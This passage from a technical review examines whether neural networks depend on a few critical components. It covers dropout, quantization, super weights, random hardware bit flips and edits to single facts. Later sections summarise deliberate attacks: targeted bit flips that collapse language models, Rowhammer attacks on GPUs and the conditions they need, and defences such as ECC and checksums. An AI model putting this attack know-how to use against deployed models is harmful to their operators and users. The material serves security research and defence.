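Some of the best evidence for redundancy comes from picking neurons at random. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) randomly chose 20% of the neurons in the layer just before the output of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They then trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10 images using only those neurons, and its accuracy was within 5% of that of a classifier using the whole layer. We would expect a large enough random subset to do nearly as well as the whole layer if the neurons were interchangeable, but not if function were concentrated in a few of them.

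This is consistent with the finding that removing 20 chosen filters ruins Inception-v3. Nanda and colleagues trained a new classifier for each subset, so they measured whether the remaining neurons still held the information, not whether the original network could use it. An output layer trained on all the neurons may give wrong answers when some are removed, until it is retrained. Their example was also fairly undemanding, since telling ten classes apart takes less information than telling 1,000 apart. They found that the number of neurons needed often depends on the task.

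### Several copies of one fact

Knowledge neurons may have duplicates too. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied "degenerate knowledge neurons", separate sets of neurons that can each express the same fact. In biology, "degenerate" describes different structures that can do the same job but also have jobs of their own. In the paper's illustration, a set of four neurons and a set of two both store the dominant variant of COVID-19, while the first also stores the capital of China and the second the capital of the United States.

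With this kind of backup, if the second set fails, the model can still name the variant but may no longer be able to name Washington, whereas ordinary duplicates would protect both facts.

To find such sets in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B, Chen, Cao and colleagues grouped strongly connected neurons, kept each group that could express the fact by itself, and then suppressed the groups one by one. As long as one group remained, the probability of the right answer typically fell by less than 20%. Suppressing the last one brought the total drop to roughly 40% to 60%. In an earlier version of the study, the average drop for GPT-2 was 9% with some groups suppressed and 56% with all of them suppressed. For groups found by a standard clustering method, the two averages were much closer, at 34% and 39%.

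Backups would produce this abrupt drop, but it is also partly a result of how the researchers selected the groups, since they kept only those that could express the fact alone. The right answer also kept about half its probability after every known group was removed. Either the search missed some of the neurons involved, or the fact also depends on parts of the model outside these groups.

Chen, Cao and colleagues also tested robustness to misspelled questions. They replaced, added or deleted parts of a question and compared the probability of the right answer before and after. Suppressing the degenerate neurons made the models more sensitive to these errors than suppressing the same number of random neurons did. Doubling the degenerate neurons' activity let the models answer some misspelled questions they had got wrong before. Duplicate stores might therefore help with imperfect inputs as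 well as with lost neurons. But these neurons also help to express the fact itself, so suppressing them may make a model more sensitive to errors simply by weakening its recall of the fact.

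## Whether networks trained to be less concentrated are less brittle

The networks in the ablation and pruning studies differ in many ways besides concentration. A more direct test would be to train two equally accurate networks, one of them under pressure to spread its function over more components, and then damage both. If concentration causes brittleness, the network trained under that pressure should lose less accuracy.

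A fair comparison also requires searching each trained network separately for its most critical components. Training may only change which components are critical, in which case removing the previously critical ones would make the new network look less brittle than it is. Few studies do this search. Most change the training and then measure some other kind of robustness.

### Dropout

Dropout is the best-known way to discourage a network from relying on particular units. At each training step, the program switches off each unit with probability $p$ and multiplies the outputs of the others by $1/(1-p)$, which keeps the expected total the same. After training, all the units stay on.

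Suppose an output is the sum of contributions $c_i$. Dropout leaves its average unchanged but adds a variance of

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i c_i^2$$

If training minimizes squared error, this variance adds to the error. When the contributions add up to 1, the sum of their squares is $1/n_{\text{eff}}$, where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of components. At $p = 0.5$, the extra error is 0.01 for the even network with 100 contributions and about 0.81 for the concentrated one, so training with dropout directly favors a larger effective number of components.

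Dropout protects less well against the loss of a whole group of units. With 50% dropout, the chance that one training step removes a particular set of 30 units is $0.5^{30}$, or about one in a billion, so training does almost nothing to prepare the network for losing them together. This may be why Ghorbani and Zou could destroy a classifier trained with 50% dropout by removing its top 30 filters, and it is consistent with the limited protection that Morcos and colleagues found.

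Limited evidence suggests that dropout makes language models less brittle. Oh and colleagues note that the Phi-3 family, unlike Llama, applies dropout to the outputs of its attention and feed-forward layers. They suggest that this, combined with longer training, may explain why Phi-3-medium withstood the loss of its massive weights much better than Phi-3-mini. But Phi-3-medium also has almost four times as many parameters, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout.

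### Dropout aimed at the critical weights

Oh and colleagues also tried dropout on the massive weights alone. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. At each training step, they randomly zeroed some of the incoming weights of the five most active neurons in the critical layer, then restored them. The probability of zeroing a weight started at 80% and fell to zero over the 579 steps, because the finished model would use all its original weights.

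They then zeroed the incoming weights of the top three neurons in each fine-tuned model and measured average accuracy on five tests, where guessing would score about 40%:

| Model and type of adapter | Ordinary fine-tuning | With targeted dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LoRA | 40.4% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, DoRA | 40.3% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7B, LoRA | 55.9% | 67.2% |
| Mistral-7B, DoRA | 56.4% | 73.3% |

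Before the attack, the two DoRA versions of Llama scored 76.1% and 76.4%. Targeted dropout therefore greatly changed damage tolerance with almost no effect on accuracy, which makes this the closest of these experiments to the ideal test.

This result is better evidence about redundancy than about concentration, though. The massive weights stayed frozen, so the intact model probably still produces massive activations and uses them, but it has learned to function without them.

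The experiment also lacks a control. Oh and colleagues attacked the same weights they had dropped during training, and did not search the fine-tuned models for new critical ones. If the models now rely on another small group of weights, this attack would miss it.

The big gap between the two kinds of adapter in Llama is another reason for caution. The adapters also modified the matrices under attack, so if the attack zeroed only the original weights, the adapter's contribution to the same neurons would have survived. DoRA separates the size of the weights from their direction, so it might have scaled that contribution back up to full strength. In that case, the backup would be in the same place as the part it replaces, and a fault that wiped out the combined weights would do as much damage as before.

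### Penalizing class selectivity

In image classifiers, researchers have controlled how strongly individual units specialize. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the training objective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{average class selectivity}$$

A negative $\alpha$ discourages units from responding mainly to one class, and a positive $\alpha$ encourages it. Reducing selectivity raised the accuracy of ResNet18, an 18-layer network, by over 2% on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not reduce accuracy, and cutting it nearly to zero reduced accuracy by about 2%. Increasing selectivity significantly lowered accuracy in every case. Specialized units were therefore largely unnecessary in these small networks. However, Ranadive and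 colleagues later found that suppressing selectivity from the start of training reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet.

*Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), by the same two researchers, tested such networks on altered images, some with natural corruptions such as noise or blur. With selectivity reduced, ResNet18's average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 13.5% to 17%, and it improved on all 15 types of corruption. ResNet50 improved on 14 of 15, and ResNet20 on 14 of 19. The results were similar when the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy on clean images.

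Networks with less selective units were, however, more vulnerable to adversarial changes, which an attacker calculates to fool a particular network. This held for both of the attacks that Leavitt and Morcos tried. (One sentence in the paper gives the reverse ordering, apparently by mistake, since it contradicts the abstract, the section heading and the surrounding text.) Selectivity made no difference on a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

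A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a small change to an image shifts 100 units by 0.01 each in a distributed network, but 10 units by 0.05 each in a selective one. If the shifts have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1 in the distributed network and 0.16 in the selective one. If an attacker makes all the shifts point the same way, the total is 1.0 in the distributed network and 0.5 in the selective one. Leavitt and Morcos offer a similar explanation. In networks with low selectivity, units respond more consistently to changes in the input, which gives an attacker more to exploit.

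These experiments do not measure brittleness, because they altered the images and left every unit in place. The missing control is to train networks with different values of $\alpha$, match them for accuracy, and remove units from each, both at random and starting with the units whose removal does the most damage.

Even that would test the claim only indirectly, because selectivity is not the same as concentration. If a network of 1,000 units has a separate group of 100 for each of ten classes, and each unit responds only to its own class, every unit has a selectivity of 1, but each class is still spread over 100 units. A unit that outputs the same large value for every image has a selectivity of 0, however much the network depends on it. The massive activations in language models are much more like that constant output, so a penalty on selectivity would do nothing to discourage them.

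### How one large value spoils the rounding of the others

Most attempts to remove massive activations and other extreme values from language models have a practical aim, which is quantization. Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. In a simple 4-bit scheme, the computer stores each number as an integer from −7 to 7 times a step size, chosen so that the largest number fits:

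$$\Delta = \frac{\max_i |x_i|}{7}$$

Rounding 0.32, −0.58 and 0.70 to 4 bits uses a step of 0.1 and gives 0.3, −0.6 and 0.7, which is fairly accurate. Adding a fourth number, 70, increases the step to 10. The 70 is stored exactly, but anything smaller than 5 in magnitude rounds to zero, including the other three numbers. With 8 bits, the integers run from −127 to 127 and the step is about 0.55, so the three numbers become 0.55, −0.55 and 0.55. *OffQ* (2026) gives this coarsening as a reason why it is still hard to run language models entirely in 4 bits.

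Ablating the large value, by contrast, removes the 70 and leaves the other numbers exact. A model can therefore lose much of its performance to rounding but little to ablation. Gemma-2-9B has massive activations, which could make rounding coarser, but Owen and colleagues found that it loses little performance when they are removed.

A method called QuaRot makes the difference especially clear, because it improves quantization without changing what the network computes. As *QuaRot* (2024) explains, we can rotate a list of numbers $x$ with a matrix $Q$ and undo the rotation in the next weight matrix $W$:

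$$(xQ)(Q^{\mathsf T}W) = xW$$

A suitable rotation turns the list (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). The total length is the same, but no number stands out. With this method, 4-bit models kept 99% of their accuracy on the study's zero-shot tasks, which the models attempt without examples, and simple rounding to 6 or 8 bits caused no loss. (*OffQ* is less satisfied with rotation, reporting that the rotated values still vary too much for reliable 4-bit use.)

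Before rounding, the rotated model gives exactly the same outputs as the original, so silencing the hidden neuron that feeds a massive activation damages both equally. But the rotated model should be less brittle to the loss of a single weight. In Llama-7B, rotation would spread the super weight over about 4,000 weights, each about 1/64 as large, so losing one of them should barely matter. Zeroing single weights in a rotated copy of Llama-7B would test this prediction.

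### Language models without massive activations

Massive activations give attention heads somewhere to send attention when no earlier token is useful. Several designs are meant to do this in another way.

Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head an extra learned key and value that belong to no token. They trained three small GPT-2 models on about two billion tokens each. One was standard, one had an extra learnable token at the start of every text, and one had the extra keys and values. All three had the same validation score, 3.04. They call this perplexity, but it is probably the logarithm of perplexity, which would put perplexity at about 21. Only the model with the extra keys and values had no massive activations.

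These two networks are promising for the ideal test because they perform equally well but differ in their extreme values. However, Sun, Chen and colleagues did not ablate components of the modified model or quantize it. Most of that model's attention went to the extra keys, so it still needed a fixed place to attend. Deleting all those keys could be as harmful as zeroing a massive activation. But each head has its own extra key, whereas in a standard model one or two early layers supply the large values that create sinks in many later heads. A single fault might therefore do less damage in the modified model.

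Three simpler designs failed to remove the massive activations. One fixed the extra key and value at zero, which gives a head somewhere to send surplus attention but doesn't supply a learned constant.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, let each head turn down its own output. If $Y$ is what the head produces and $X$ is the current token's list of numbers, the gated output is

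$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)$$

where $W_\theta$ holds the gate's weights and $\sigma$ here squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1. A head with nothing useful to add can close its gate instead of attending to a sink. The team tested this in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| | Largest activation (average over layers) | Attention on first token | Perplexity | MMLU |
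|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79% |
| Gate on each head's output | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82% |
| Gate on the values | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 | 59.17% |
| Gate on each head's output, never below 0.5 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05% |

The gate on each head's output cut the largest activations by a factor of 11 and improved the model. Adding extra heads or extra experts helped less, even though they added at least as many parameters as the gate. The gain from the gate was smaller in a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, where perplexity fell from 6.180 to 6.130.

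Removing extreme values seems to be only part of the reason for the improvement. In the last row of the table, a gate that can never close further than halfway left the large activations mostly in place but still lowered perplexity by 0.126. Qiu and colleagues attribute some of the benefit to the gate's non-linearity, which lets a head compute more complex functions.

The main experiments comparing the gated and ungated models include neither quantization nor targeted ablation. Researchers could start by looking for super experts in the ungated model, because it balances the use of its experts over a large batch, which Ceramic suspects produces critical weights in Qwen3. They could then repeat the search in the gated model. They should also test the effect of damaging the gates. Setting a gate's weights to zero would fix its value at 0.5, about four times the average of 0.116, so heads that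 normally contribute little would add a lot of unwanted output.

Qiu and colleagues also trained two models that would be even better suited to an ablation test. Both have 48 layers and 1.7 billion parameters, but only one normalizes the output of every attention and feed-forward layer before adding it to the residual stream, which should keep massive activations out. Perplexity was 7.407 with the extra normalization and 7.421 without it, although the learning rates also differed. Gemma-2 uses the same kind of normalization, and its performance barely fell when Oh and colleagues zeroed its massive weights. Running the same test on Qiu and colleagues' two models would help show whether the normalization is the reason.

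### Training for quantization

Other models are trained from the start to be quantized. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens. Its training included a penalty on extreme values in layer outputs and learned limits on the inputs to each layer. With 4-bit weights and activations, the model was competitive with an ordinary 16-bit model.

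Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization*, changed training in three ways. They replaced the usual optimizer, Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, with Muon, which doesn't favor particular coordinates. They gave each normalization step a single scale instead of one per coordinate. They also added a learned matrix that spreads out large values from the token embeddings.

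Park and colleagues tested their method on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on one trillion tokens. They measured extreme values by excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and grows as rare, very large values become more important. It was 0.04 in their model and as high as 1,818.56 in standard ones. Rounded to 4 bits, their model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. These scores reflect both each model's quality before rounding and how much it lost in rounding. The method added only 2% overhead to training.

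This is good evidence that extreme values result from how we train language models and are not essential to them. It is weaker evidence about critical components, because a model could have no unusually large values and still depend on four ordinary-looking neurons. Researchers would have to search for such neurons with a method that doesn't look for large values, such as ranking weights by their estimated effect on the error.

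*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) describes V-scale, a design that substantially reduces massive activations in Llama-like models but keeps the attention sinks. With 8-bit numbers and a separate step size for each token, models with and without V-scale performed almost as well as at 16 bits. With one fixed step size for all tokens, the model without V-scale could find almost no facts hidden in a text of 2,048 tokens, while the V-scale model still found many. This agrees with the rounding example, since separate step sizes confine the coarse rounding to the few tokens that have massive activations, while a shared step size spreads it to all tokens.

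Papers often call such gains "robustness". For example, *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) presents a design that gives attention an explicit null destination, and argues that the method can strengthen models' "core robustness" by improving quantization and reducing sinks. Readers could easily take the term to include surviving the loss of a component, which is a separate question.

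*Attention Sink in Transformers* notes that these training methods require training a model from scratch and that most add computation. They can't be applied to the existing models whose critical weights researchers have already located.

### Specialization and weight-sparse transformers

Spreading work over more components can also make a network harder to understand, because specialized parts are easier to interpret. Weight-sparse transformers take the opposite approach for this reason. Training forces most of their weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections, and researchers can hope to trace the small circuit that performs a given task.

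Suppose a neuron in an ordinary network adds up 1,000 equal inputs, and a neuron in a sparse network adds up 10. Losing one connection removes 0.1% of the ordinary neuron's total and 10% of the sparse neuron's, so by this measure the sparse network is more concentrated.

The whole network could still be less brittle. If it performed 1,000 tasks, each with its own circuit of 100 connections and no backup, losing one connection would ruin one task and leave the other 999 intact. By contrast, removing one particular weight from Llama-7B damages nearly everything it does. But if all the circuits shared a component, such as one that supplies a constant to every attention head, losing that component could damage every task, however few connections each neuron has.

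Finding a small circuit doesn't show which of these cases applies. Researchers can ablate everything outside the circuit and check that the network still performs the task, but this only shows that the circuit is enough for the task. The intact network may contain a second circuit that could take over. To see whether it does, they would have to ablate only the first circuit.

A fair comparison between the sparse network and an ordinary transformer would match them for perplexity, remove the same share of nonzero weights from each, and score every task separately as well as overall. Matching perplexity is difficult because forbidding most connections limits what a network of a given size can compute. The sparse network may need many more neurons to reach the same perplexity, and any difference in brittleness could come from those extra neurons.

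## Which real faults reach the critical components

Even if a few components are critical and irreplaceable, a network fails only when something damages them. How likely that is depends on whether the fault is a random hardware error, an attack or a deliberate change by developers.

### The odds for a random error

Suppose a model with seven billion weights has six super weights, the most that Yu and colleagues found in any model. An error in one weight, chosen uniformly at random, hits a super weight with probability

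$$\frac{6}{7{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{1.2\ \text{billion}}$$

These odds rise when many copies of a model run for years. If each copy suffered one such error a day, a hit would occur about once every 32 years across 100,000 copies, and about once every four months across ten million.

A random error is more likely to hit a larger critical component, but less likely to disable it when it does. The three super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B contain about 0.046% of its weights, so about one random error in 2,200 lands in one of them. However, an error in one weight doesn't necessarily disable the whole expert.

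Hardware errors also differ from ablation, because they typically flip one of the bits that store a number. In float16, a common 16-bit format, one bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's scale) and ten hold the fraction. A single flip can change an ordinary weight of 0.02 as follows:

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.02 |
| One of the ten fraction bits | 0.016 to 0.028 |
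| One of the four lower exponent bits | 0.00008 to 0.32 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1,311 |

A flip in a super weight may therefore do little, but flipping the top exponent bit of an ordinary small weight multiplies it by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. One bit in 16 is a top exponent bit, so a random flip is about 70 million times more likely to hit one than to hit a super weight. Random errors can create a harmful value almost anywhere, even in a network with no critical weights.

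### What injected faults do to language models

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested three language models with about four to nine billion weights. In each trial they flipped one bit at a random place, either in a stored weight or in a value the model had just computed. Averaged over the three models, scores fell by at most about four percentage points on any multiple-choice task and five on any math or code task.

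A few flips do far more damage than the average. Phi-3.5-mini answered 84.0% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and 82.7% when a random bit flipped in a value it computed while reading the question. When the flip always hit the top exponent bit, accuracy fell to 62.8%, while flips in any other position left it above 80%. A random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in sixteen, and one-sixteenth of that 21-point loss is 1.3 points. This matches the average loss from random flips, so this one bit position could account for nearly all the damage.

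Errors in computed values did the most harm in the last three or four blocks, whereas super weights usually occur in the first few. Huang and colleagues explain that later layers partly correct earlier errors, and the last blocks have few layers after them. The down projection was the most sensitive part of the last block.

In tests, a mixture-of-experts relative of Phi was less sensitive to errors in stored weights, because only 20% to 30% of its experts were active. One error in the router can severely damage performance, but the router holds less than 0.1% of the weights.

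Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, injected faults at a lower level, into the instructions that a graphics processor (GPU) executes. They tested six models with up to 3.2 billion weights. One fault caused a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight faults did so in 85.6%. If each of the eight independently had a 21.7% chance of causing trouble, we would expect

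$$1 - (1 - 0.217)^8 \approx 86\%$$

The close match suggests that additional faults mainly gave the system more chances to fail, not that it withstood several faults before failing. As faults accumulated, crashes became the main problem, mostly caused by the program accessing an invalid memory address. A program can crash this way however evenly function is distributed across its neural network's components.

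Chai and colleagues also traced 200 cases in which the model finished but gave a different output. Wrong numerical values caused 89% of them. In one, a flipped exponent bit turned a value of about 0.2 into $6.8 \times 10^{37}$. In Llama-3.2-3B, errors in the first block were much more harmful than errors in later blocks, which differs from the pattern Huang and colleagues found. Massive activations might explain this, since they also form early, but researchers would have to check whether the harmful faults disturbed them.

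Integer formats help separate the effect of a flip's size from that of its location. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so a flip can't make a weight larger than the format's maximum. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, in which about three of every 10,000 bits flipped at random. Perplexity stayed near normal in most trials but rose above 100 in 26, or 5.2%. Replaying the faults from some of the failed trials one at a time revealed single flips that could cause severe damage.

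An estimated 180 such bits would explain this failure rate. If flipping any one of $m$ bits is enough to ruin the model, the chance of hitting at least one is $1 - (1 - 0.0003)^m$, which equals 5.2% when $m$ is about 180. OPT-125M has at most about a billion bits in its weights, so the chance that one random flip hits one of the 180 would be about one in several million. The estimate assumes that each collapse came from a single bit, but combinations of flips may have caused some of them. Still, this is better evidence than the float16 results that random faults can reach critical places.

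Experts disagree about whether 8-bit storage makes models safer. *BitFlipScope* (2025), which presents a method for locating corrupted parts of a model, cites larger changes per flip as a reason to test on 8-bit weights. Huang and colleagues found that integer formats recovered from errors best, and that bfloat16, whose longer exponent allows larger jumps than float16, recovered worst. Both can be right, because a typical flip changes an 8-bit integer by a larger proportion, but the worst flip changes a floating-point number far more.

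### Errors that reach running models

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits with the data, usually enough to correct one flipped bit in a small group and detect two. ECC would have corrected most single flips before the model used them, so the injected memory faults above are more severe than what happens on many real machines.

In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied 855 days of error logs from a computing system with 1,168 GPUs. The average time between errors was over 30 times as long for GPU memory as for other GPU hardware. The logs don't include single-bit memory errors, because ECC corrects them automatically. A failed job is much easier to notice in such a system than a damaged weight, and logs of detected errors can't be used to measure how often a wrong result went unnoticed.

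Silent errors can also occur during training, where one bad update may alter many weights. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, studied intermittent errors in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Some errors caused only brief spikes in the model's training error, while others left its weights permanently different from those of a fault-free run. When a detector flagged a suspicious update, recomputing the latest training step limited the damage.

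*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes tests on real faulty machines, in which the effects of the faults varied from machine to machine. Only a few such machines were available, because manufacturers' tests remove most faulty hardware before it reaches a data center.

### Deliberate bit flips

The odds for random faults don't apply to an attacker who can choose which bit to flip. *SBFA* (2025) reports that one well-chosen flip reduced the accuracy of several language models almost to zero. The critical bits were in many layers and types of weight. This result is strong evidence of brittleness but weak evidence of concentration, since an attacker may be able to make an ordinary weight harmful by enlarging it.

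Bit flips that damage a language model can also damage models built from it. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) selected bits in language models and flipped the same bits in image-and-text models built from them, without a new search. Accuracy fell by at least half in the tested configurations. Keeping a derived model private therefore offers limited protection if its base model is public.

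These attacks require a way to alter memory. Rowhammer, a hardware weakness in which intense activity in one row of memory disturbs neighboring rows, can flip bits. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU. A single flip of the top exponent bit reduced the average accuracy of five image classifiers from 71.3% to 0.1%, while flips in the fraction bits changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

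The attack's flip landed on a different weight in each attempt, and within eight attempts the worst flip had removed over 99% of the classifiers' accuracy on average. The attack did not need to find the most important weight, because this kind of fault could do enough damage in ordinary weights.

The attack worked only if the attacker was allowed to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, ECC was off, and both users' data were in the same region of memory. The team saw no bit flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080. Turning on ECC would have stopped the attack, but it takes up about 6% of the GPU's memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

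A stronger attack has since weakened that defense. On four models of workstation GPU, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced 500 to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier attacks. With ECC on, an A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error made the GPU unusable until it was reset. The team also gained administrator control of the computer despite ECC. An attacker with that control could presumably edit a model's weights directly, without relying on where a flip lands.

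OSG (2026) relays NVIDIA's guidance to operators of shared research computers that ECC is still worth enabling but isn't complete protection. The guidance also recommends isolating the computer's main memory from the GPU, monitoring for memory errors and reviewing who can share each GPU.

### Protecting a small critical set

When a network's function is concentrated in a few weights, protecting those weights takes little memory. Six 16-bit weights occupy 12 bytes, while the whole seven-billion-weight model occupies 14 gigabytes. A program could keep two spare copies of the six in another 24 bytes, compare all three copies regularly and restore any value that differed from the other two. The spare copies would have to be stored where the same fault or attacker couldn't reach them.

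Protecting only the super weights would leave out ordinary weights that become dangerous when a bit flips, so practical schemes cover more of the model. *SANAI* (2026) proposes error correction for the most sensitive weights and stores the extra bits inside less sensitive ones. Its configuration for defending against attacks covers 10% of the weights and uses about 9.2% of the model's bits, without adding storage. By the paper's estimate, conventional error-correcting codes add about 12.5% to storage.

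*RangeGuard* (2026) detects the worst flips by the implausible values they produce. It labels each number with its expected range and stores the labels in space that the memory already reserves for error correction. If a flip changed a weight from 0.02 to 1,311, the weight would no longer match its label. A single flip could significantly reduce the accuracy of an unprotected Llama-3.2-1B, but the protected model remained reliable when one bit in a million flipped, or about 20,000 flips across its 1.2 billion 16-bit weights.

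Checksums can detect errors in the calculations. If a layer multiplies inputs $A$ by weights $W$ to get $Y$, the column totals of $Y$ should equal the column totals of $A$ multiplied by $W$, and a mismatch reveals an arithmetic error. This check can't detect that $W$ was already corrupted, because both sides would use the same wrong weights. Detecting that requires a checksum from before the corruption. *ReaLM* (2025) similarly leaves memory faults to ECC and uses checksum-style methods for calculation errors.

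Huang and colleagues found that selective protection works here too. Checksums on the down projections and other layers that don't expand their input recovered 80% to 90% of the accuracy lost to faults, and those layers account for only about 31% of the matrix multiplication work.

### Fine-tuning and edits to single facts

Fine-tuning can change far more weights than a hardware fault, but it doesn't seem to disturb the known critical components much. Yu and colleagues' super weights and Qin and colleagues' critical neurons both stayed in place after further training. Subramanian and colleagues argue that the model's error curves so sharply around super weights that ordinary training makes only small updates to them. This could explain why the components stayed in place, and why full fine-tuning can succeed even though training only the weights they call super weights ruined their models.

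Researchers have found that some effects of safety training are concentrated in a small part of a model, so developers can't assume those effects have survived a change just because the model's general abilities have.

Editing a single fact has caused much worse failures. ROME changes a model's output about one fact by altering the weights of one layer. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports that some single ROME edits raised perplexity above 1,000 in all three language models tested. The worst edit to Llama-2-7B raised its perplexity to 7,751, compared with 37 after an edit that caused no collapse.

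Some ROME edits caused language models to collapse mainly because the software calculated the change incorrectly, although the result looks like damage to a critical component. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traces the collapses to code that calculated one quantity inconsistently, which made some updates far too large. Among the edits that caused collapse, the highest perplexities in three models were 26,085, 25,909 and 10,575. With a consistent calculation, they were 71, 52 and 33.

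These collapses are poor evidence that facts depend on irreplaceable components, because the corrected method could edit the same facts without breaking the models. Repeated editing is still risky. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) presents a corrected version that avoids sudden collapse over a series of edits, but the updates still grow and performance declines as edits accumulate.
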